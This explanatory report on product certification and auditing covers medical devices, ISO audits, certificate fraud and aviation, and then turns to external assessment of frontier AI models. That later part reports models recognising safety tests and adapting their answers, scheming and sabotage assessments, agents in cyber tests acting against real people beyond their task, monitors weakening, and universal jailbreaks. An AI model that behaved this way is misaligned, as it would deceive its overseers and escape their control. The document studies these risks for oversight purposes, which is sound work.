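A change plan would also suit the CV tool. Before every update, the maker could compare how often the tool rejects qualified men and qualified women, and withhold the new version if the difference exceeds a set limit. Establishing who was qualified is harder than checking the stroke software's answers. A later scan usually shows whether a patient had a stroke, but two recruiters may disagree about whether an applicant was qualified, and an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

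Approval based on equivalence to an already approved product, known as a predicate, would work less well for tools that rank job applicants' CVs. Two stroke programs check the same kind of scan for the same condition, but two CV tools may rank accountants almost identically and nurses very differently, so results for one would be weak evidence about the other.

General-purpose models fit this system only once somebody gives them a specific use. IntuitionLabs' guide includes a 2026 clearance for Aidoc's triage product, which uses a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks). FDA could compare that product with other triage software because it had a defined use. The clearance does not show how the same kind of model would summarise a legal file or respond to a request for help with a cyberattack.

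FDA has said that products with generative AI may need to go through the De Novo route and may need a plan for monitoring performance after release. A maker that builds such a product on another company's model also has to control which version it uses. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, the maker can't first run the tests its change plan requires.

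## Does certification make products safer?

The recall studies of AI medical devices couldn't show how much harm FDA's reviews prevent, because every device in them had passed one. ISO 9001 is easier to study because companies choose whether to get certified, so researchers can compare those that did with similar ones that didn't. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists ran a randomised trial of auditors. The research suggests that certification usually brings some improvement, though less than a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies implies. It also shows that an audit can be nearly worthless if the auditor has reasons to please the client.

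### Careful companies are likelier to seek certificates

Suppose there are 200 software companies. Half are careful and have two serious faults a year, and half are careless and have six. Eighty of the careful companies and twenty of the careless ones get a certificate without changing how they work. The certified companies then average 2.8 faults a year and the others 5.2, so the certificate appears to cut faults by almost half.

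Economists call this selection. A hospital choosing a supplier can still use the certificate, because the more careful companies are the ones that hold it. But if a law required all 200 companies to hold it, the average would stay at four faults, and the hospital could no longer use the certificate to tell the companies apart.

*Shedding light on causation between ISO 9001 and improved business performance* (Dick, Heras and Casadesús, 2008) examined studies that followed companies over time. It found some evidence that certification improves business results, but also that companies that are already better tend to seek certificates, so the published benefits may well be inflated.

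Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing each certified company with an uncertified one that looked similar beforehand. Levine and Toffel (2010) did this with nearly 1,000 California companies in *Quality Management and Job Quality*. The certified companies were far less likely to go out of business later, and those that survived grew faster. Injuries to their workers became slightly less frequent, but the total cost of injuries didn't fall. Matching can't remove every difference, though. Managers who expect growth may be more willing to pay for a certificate, and those expectations don't appear in the records.

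The evidence closest to product safety comes from factories that make medical devices. Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, used FDA inspections over 13 years to judge how well plants followed the required processes. FDA inspectors are better judges than the plant or its auditor because they have no stake in the certificate. On average, plants complied better after certification, but those that had certified early later lost some of the gain. The yearly audits of certified plants evidently didn't prevent this decline, so a long-held certificate may be weaker evidence than a new one. Process compliance also doesn't guarantee safety, because a plant can follow every procedure and still make a badly designed device.

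Studies of workplace safety measure harm more directly. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, was a management-system standard for protecting workers. Like ISO 9001, it required procedures but set no limit on accidents. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than others, and that certification reduced the number by about another 20%.

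In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) also found that safety improved after certification in a sample of 211 US-listed manufacturers. The gains were larger at companies with more complex operations and at those where a fault in one step quickly disrupts the next.

These results are encouraging for management systems, but workplace injuries are unusually visible. An injured worker is on the premises, misses shifts and may claim compensation, so managers learn about the accident and have a financial reason to prevent the next one. The CV tool's maker has no similar way of learning that the tool has rejected a qualified woman.

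### Certificates with little work behind them

Averages also hide big differences between certified companies. Researchers call compliance symbolic when a company holds the certificate but doesn't use the certified procedures in its daily work. In *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed certified companies in China and concluded that the companies chose how seriously to comply. Companies followed ISO 9000 more closely if their customers cared about it, checked on them and seemed likely to punish lapses.

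Some companies skip only part of the standard. *Decoupling of a management standard* (Georgiev and Georgiev, 2023) studied 21 certified organisations in Bulgaria. Managers deliberately ignored some leadership and documentation requirements that their organisations had formally adopted, and the organisations kept their certificates. Georgiev and Georgiev see this as a reason for ISO to make the standard more flexible. They may be right, since some of the skipped paperwork was probably useless. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate which requirements a company ignores, and the leadership requirements include top managers taking responsibility for whether the management system works.

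Outright fraud is harder to measure. For *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (2019), Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral interviewed 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors who worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. They describe four kinds of fake certificate:

- a forged copy of another company's certificate
- a certificate from a body without accreditation
- a certificate from an accredited body, based on little more than copied paperwork
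- a certificate for a full quality system that the company doesn't use, with invented records to show the auditor

Companies could easily buy genuine certificates they didn't deserve, which was apparently a bigger problem than forgery. One interviewee had been offered a certificate for about €6,000. Around 70% said that auditors might renew a certificate without visiting the company. An American certifier closed its new Chinese office after realising that some 700 certificates the office had submitted for approval within a few weeks were fake.

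Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral found their interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the interviews can't show how common fakes are. Interviewees thought that unused quality systems were widespread in other countries too. As buyers, some trusted certificates from the large international certifiers, while others ignored certificates and audited every supplier themselves, so certification saved them no work.

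Similar accusations arose in 2026 against Delve, a startup that sells software to help companies prepare for two kinds of security assessment. One is SOC 2, in which an outside auditor reports on how a company protects its customers' data, and the other is certification to ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security. In March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of producing fake evidence, drafting the auditors' conclusions and relying on certifiers that approved whatever they received. Infinity Compliance reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations and called them "falsified".

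*The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance company, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports that found conclusions written in advance. It also says that some customers paid $6,000 to $15,000 for a package covering both assessments, far less than traditional auditors charge. Software can make audits cheaper, so a low price proves nothing by itself, but someone still has to spend time checking whether the evidence is true. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

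Certifiers audit AI management under the same basic rules as information security, so a business like the one DeepDelver describes could just as easily sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. After fake ISO certificates spread during the pandemic, Quality Digest recommended checking certificates in CertSearch, a database run by the International Accreditation Forum. This can help buyers spot forgeries, but a genuine certificate from a careless auditor would still pass the check.

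### Who pays the auditor

In most certification markets, the company seeking a certificate chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports problems may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Independence rules address only part of this conflict. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, bars a certifier from advising its client on AI management, but the client can still hire a different certifier next time.

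Gujarat's pollution audits show how badly certification can fail, even under rules that look strict. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh approval every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

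Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had audits under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
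- Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. The percentages below are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all pollutants together.

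| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | About 56% | About 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The gap shrank by about 80%. Auditors under the old rules reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles, an air pollutant, while the engineers put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

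Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants. The drop probably depended on the regulator's willingness to act. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, and it reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better audits might have given it accurate figures without reducing pollution.

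The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another, because a plant could secretly pay its auditor for a good report if nobody repeated the measurements, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned to plants. The findings come from one Indian state, and auditors elsewhere may be more honest. Even so, the trial is the strongest evidence available on how to fix the conflict of interest, because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random.

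### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

An auditor can also miss fraud without taking part in it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to an estimated 400,000 women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, was PIP's notified body and approved its quality system and the design of the implants, which used medical-grade silicone. For years, PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone instead.

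TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records in that period or had any implants tested. The records might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it made. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A British government review later found that PIP's implants ruptured about twice as often as others but found no sign of long-term toxic effects.

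The Court ruled that EU law had not imposed a general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. French and German courts have since disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable to the women.

EU law is now stricter. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the maker's devices. For the highest-risk devices, they must also, where appropriate, compare the amount of material the maker bought with the number of devices it produced.

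A certifier could make a similar comparison for the stroke software. Every file has a digital fingerprint, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. The certifier could record the hash of the version it tested and compare it with the hash of the copy that a hospital runs. This check is much cheaper than testing silicone, but it is harder if the software runs on the maker's servers, because the hospital then receives only the results. The certifier would need access to those servers, preferably without giving notice.

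### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, the manufacturer's employees do much of the certifier's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each aircraft design, but it can authorise Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing's engineers often know more about the details than the FAA's do. Flying became extremely safe while the FAA relied on such arrangements, but the 737 MAX crashes showed that they can fail.

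The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. New flight-control software called MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and again in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until a plane crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

During development, Boeing had made MCAS able to move the tail about four times as far in a single activation. Boeing didn't have to give the FAA a new safety assessment for this change. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

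Boeing had also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report revealed that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. In aviation, the worst expected effect of a failure determines how much analysis the maker must do, so Boeing's optimistic assumption about pilots reduced the scrutiny of the software. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by the committee, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

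Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now review the safety assumptions behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval, and it must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. It can fine managers who interfere with these employees' work. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from both sensors.

The failure is relevant to the change plans FDA accepts for AI medical devices. If the stroke software's maker strengthens a feature beyond its plan's limits, someone outside the company has to review it again, including any assumption about how quickly a doctor would notice a mistake. The EU's rules require even less outside scrutiny of the CV tool than Boeing had, because no authority has to approve the maker's assessment. This may be reasonable because the possible harm is much smaller, but pressure on the company's engineers could affect the result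 without any outsider noticing.

### Conditions for a useful certificate

Gujarat's regulator got honest reports once the auditors no longer depended on the plants for their income and knew that someone might repeat their work. A city could arrange audits of CV-screening tools in the same way, by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee charged to the tools' makers. New York's Local Law 144 instead lets employers choose and pay their own auditors.

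Repeating a fifth of the tests would discourage cheating more than it may seem to. An auditor who falsified one result would have only a 20% chance of having that test repeated, but after ten false results, the chance of at least one being repeated would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The tests would also be easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a factory's emissions vary from week to week, while a fixed version of the CV tool should rank the same applications in much the same way every time. The first auditor would have to keep that version and the test data for the second auditor to use.

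The auditor also has to measure the right thing. In Gujarat, the law had set limits for each pollutant, and the measurements showed whether a plant met them. New York's audit would miss the CV tool's bias and give it a perfect result, even if many honest auditors repeated the audit.

Someone must then be willing to act on a bad result. That can be a regulator, as in Gujarat, or customers, as Christmann and Taylor found in China. Hospitals could do this for the stroke software, since they have their own reasons to avoid missed strokes and could refuse to renew a contract. Employers have less reason to act on behalf of rejected applicants, so certifying the CV tool depends more on a regulator.

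Management-system audits are the hardest to improve this way. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the first. A second auditor of the CV tool's maker might interview different staff, read different complaints and reach a different opinion about the same ISO/IEC 42001 system, even if both auditors were honest. A regulator could still catch an auditor who never visited or who accepted invented records, but would struggle to prove that one had been too lenient.

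## Can a frontier model be certified?

A second auditor can repeat a test of the CV tool because the tool has one job and the first auditor can keep the tested version. A frontier model has many uses, its maker changes it often, and it may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Outside assessors can still learn a lot about the model, but not enough to certify that it is safe in general.

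### Why the earlier methods fit badly

The FDA's review of the stroke software and the software's safety case both start from one intended use. A company could make a similar case for one product built on a frontier model. But people will also use the model to write legal letters, run other software and do things its maker never considered. The rule of three has limited value here because nobody can draw a random sample of those future uses.

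Users also discover new abilities after release. A model that fails a hacking task in the laboratory may succeed with better tools, clearer instructions or more time. Test results are therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do.

New versions also make certification difficult. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as companies adjust the model and the software around it and people use it in new ways. The FDA's change plans work when a maker can describe its changes in advance. A frontier developer usually hopes its next model will have new abilities, but it may not know what they will be.

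Certification before release also doesn't cover the risks from developers' own use of new models, which often begins some time earlier. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that some of the worst risks may arise during this period. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. In 2026, autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

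METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has therefore tried assessing developers at regular intervals instead of waiting for each release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they themselves used and monitored AI.

### What assessors test

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it by acting alone. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups test how well the model could work on its own for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Success on a test proves that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, for the reason given above.

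These tests can themselves be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took actions against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It could resume most of its testing around the start of October. The restrictions protect outsiders, but they may make a test less like a real attack and easier for a model to recognise as a test.

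Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get around the protections that stop a model from giving dangerous help. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way past a model's safety rules. In December 2025, the UK government reported that the time testers needed to find one had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found some way around the protections of every system they tested. The need for several hours of expert work may stop a casual user, but probably not an organised group.

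An alignment assessment looks for signs that a model works against its developer's intentions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly subverting the developer in pursuit of other goals). Apollo compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with earlier versions of itself. Because there is no agreed pass mark for deception, such a comparison is often easier to interpret than a single score.

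Assessors also review the developer's risk report, in which the developer explains why it considers the risk from its models acceptable. They check whether the evidence supports that conclusion, and sometimes see unpublished internal material.

### When a model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers its evaluators expect and behave differently in daily use.

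Suppose assessors run 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Now suppose the model identified 960 of those runs as possible tests and would have behaved well in them regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Then only the other 40 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the rate rises to about 7%.

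A model's written remarks about being tested could overstate or understate how much testing affects its behaviour. The model may behave no differently after mentioning a possible test, but it could also recognise a test without writing that down. Assessors also need to know how often it identifies real work as a possible test. If it did so just as often when helping customers, its good behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour in use.

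Comparisons between versions raise the same question. Suppose an older model broke its rules in 300 of 1,000 tests and its successor did so in 30, but the successor's outputs mentioned far more often that it might be in a test. The drop could be due to better training or to better recognition of tests.

To separate the two explanations, assessors could look only at the tests in which the successor's output showed no suspicion that it was being tested. If it misbehaved just as rarely in those, its recognition of tests would probably not be the whole explanation.

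Assessors can respond by making tests more realistic, for example by removing inconsistent data and implausible replies from software tools. They can also look for misbehaviour outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for problems. Records of real work are less likely to contain behaviour adapted to a test, but they may include few of the situations that worry assessors most.

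A monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions and its written reasoning about its task (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but assessors may not be able to rely on it for long. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews, published research and internal analysis to examine how AI systems might become harder to oversee. By December, AISI had measured this change in its pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

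### Safety cases and risk reports under review

A safety case for a frontier model has to combine these imperfect kinds of evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and outside assessors try to verify or falsify them. Apollo is trying this at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine, all about whether models secretly subvert their developers' intentions. In plainer words, they are:

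- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Assessors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim depends on the others. If a model's reasoning is undetectable, a clean record during internal use may only mean that nobody noticed the attempts. If the model recognises the tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence about whether training went wrong. An assessor who confirmed three of the claims would still have a weak case for the company's conclusion.

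Most of the published experience with outside review comes from METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The next review covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). According to PulseAugur, which publishes machine-generated news summaries, METR's concerns included that the model's ability to recognise tests could weaken the alignment assessment and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

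Anthropic revised that report while the review was under way. METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. Something similar happened in May, when METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section on AI that automates research. Outside review therefore seems to have improved the published text, although Anthropic might have made some of the changes anyway.

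The review of Anthropic's August 2026 report was more critical. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the August report also gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording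 was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to the twofold threshold.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but outsiders can't check METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence.

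### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a month of tests through a public website from a year of auditing inside the company. An AAL describes how much confidence an audit deserves, whereas a safety integrity level describes how dangerous the product is.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
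| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best that assessors had achieved |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
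| AAL-4 | Also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The top level is demanding because the auditor would have to find what the company chose not to show. For instance, it might need to establish that nobody is training a stronger model on computers missing from the company's records. Brundage and colleagues suggest research and trials to make the two highest levels possible.

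The paper also proposes that audits cover the whole organisation, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Depending on the level, the auditor could ask for records of computing use, details of training and interviews with staff. Auditors would face strict rules, and a body could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already do such work, so they have an interest in seeing more of it.

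METR's access at Anthropic has probably moved closer to AAL-2 since January, because METR can now see more internal information and examine more than one model. But the level describes what the auditor knows, so a heavily redacted AAL-2 audit could leave the public with less to check than an open AAL-1 test.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' own announcements describe the arrangements that followed, which differ considerably.

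| Assessor | What it examines and sees | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff work on site, with employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on selected models, training data, monitoring records and interviews | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
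| METR at OpenAI | Staff look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and plan to test its monitors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
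| Goodfire at OpenAI | Staff analyse models' internal workings | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

METR's team at Anthropic has company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) emphasises that the company cannot block METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

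Apollo Research's assessors at OpenAI work under tighter limits. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

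Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Informal conversations matter because employees can point out problems an assessor wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

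It is hard to agree on what to redact because the same facts can be both trade secrets and evidence of risk. A record of how a company trained its model could help a competitor and also reveal what made the model deceptive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that, before the agreements, both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if a finding can go out of date within weeks, a long delay could leave readers with a report on a model that few people still use.

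Transluce's agreement offers a partial solution. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, including those about internal-only models, and can hear disputes about access. This means at least one group apart from the company's managers will see all the evidence, though that group is still part of the wider OpenAI organisation.

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI selected the assessors, approves Transluce's individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Neither OpenAI's pilots nor METR's work at Anthropic combines random assignment, repeat measurements and a regulator with real powers, as Gujarat's reformed pollution audits did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to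 AI companies socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR itself has disclosed the social ties. It showed that it is willing to criticise Anthropic when the two disagreed over the early-warning threshold, but it can't make the company do anything.

### What a certificate could say today

Certification requires a standard, and no agreed standard separates acceptable frontier models from unacceptable ones. An assessor can check a model against a set of thresholds, as METR did, but the developer chose those thresholds. A general certificate of safety would also have to cover uses that nobody has thought of and behaviour that tests may not reveal.

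A narrower statement could still be honest and useful. For an imaginary frontier model, it might read like this:

- Six assessors examined version 4.1 and its safeguards between 1 September and 15 October.
- Experts took nine hours to find a general way past the safeguards against help with biological weapons.
- The model attempted no sabotage in 1,000 tests, but voiced suspicion of a test in 960 of them.
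- The assessors did not see records of computing use, and the company redacted part of the evidence on sabotage.
- The statement expires after three months, or earlier if the company changes the model or its safeguards.

The last condition follows Brundage and colleagues, who want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. They propose occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automated checks in between.

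A hospital could not use this statement as evidence that a stroke product built on version 4.1 finds strokes. It would still need the product's own test results. A bank worried about cyberattacks would also learn little from the statement, because the hypothetical assessment didn't test for them.

Assessors can more reliably certify what the developer has done. With enough access, they could check whether monitors covered all internal use in the past six months, whether staff investigated every alarm, and whether managers followed the company's own rules before a release. A second assessor could repeat these checks because they concern records and events. The checks would also cover the period before release, when there is not yet a certificate for the finished model.

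## Which governments review frontier models before release?

Chinese law requires companies to complete a security assessment before they offer most chatbots to the public. The US government asks developers for early access to their most capable models, and in June 2026 it restricted new models from Anthropic for 18 days and from OpenAI for 13 days. The EU makes developers assess their own models but doesn't approve releases. Most other arrangements are voluntary, or check whether a company followed its own rules.

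### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with companies. The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the department's standards institute, NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had carried out 40 evaluations by then, according to SenX AI (2026), a daily news digest.

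This testing shows the government what new models can do, and it gives the company tests from people who may know more about cyberattacks than its own staff. But a company that dislikes the results can release the model anyway.

Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to delay a release.

### The executive order of June 2026

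In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose strong hacking abilities alarmed the US government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order covers only cyberattacks, so it doesn't direct agencies to check whether a model could help make a biological weapon or might deceive its developer.

According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, since that period comes before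 the partners' access.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The Congressional Research Service warns that even the final period may be too short to find every risk, and that major developers could decline to take part. It also points out that government systems holding sensitive details of unreleased models would attract attackers.

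Under a clause in Trump's executive order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On the day Trump signed the order, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers would keep control over when they released their models.

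That was a fair reading of the order, but the clause limits only what the section on frontier models authorises. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Two restricted releases

Governments use export controls to restrict who can receive sensitive technology abroad. American controls also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national receives the technology inside the United States. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the broadcaster DW. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, presumably because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality.

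Two weeks later, the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the technology might reach people who shouldn't have it. Another developer could not easily turn either phrase into a test for its own model.

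According to the same announcement, a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. For 18 days, therefore, Anthropic had legally needed a licence to serve foreign users, although the models were already on the market when the requirement began.

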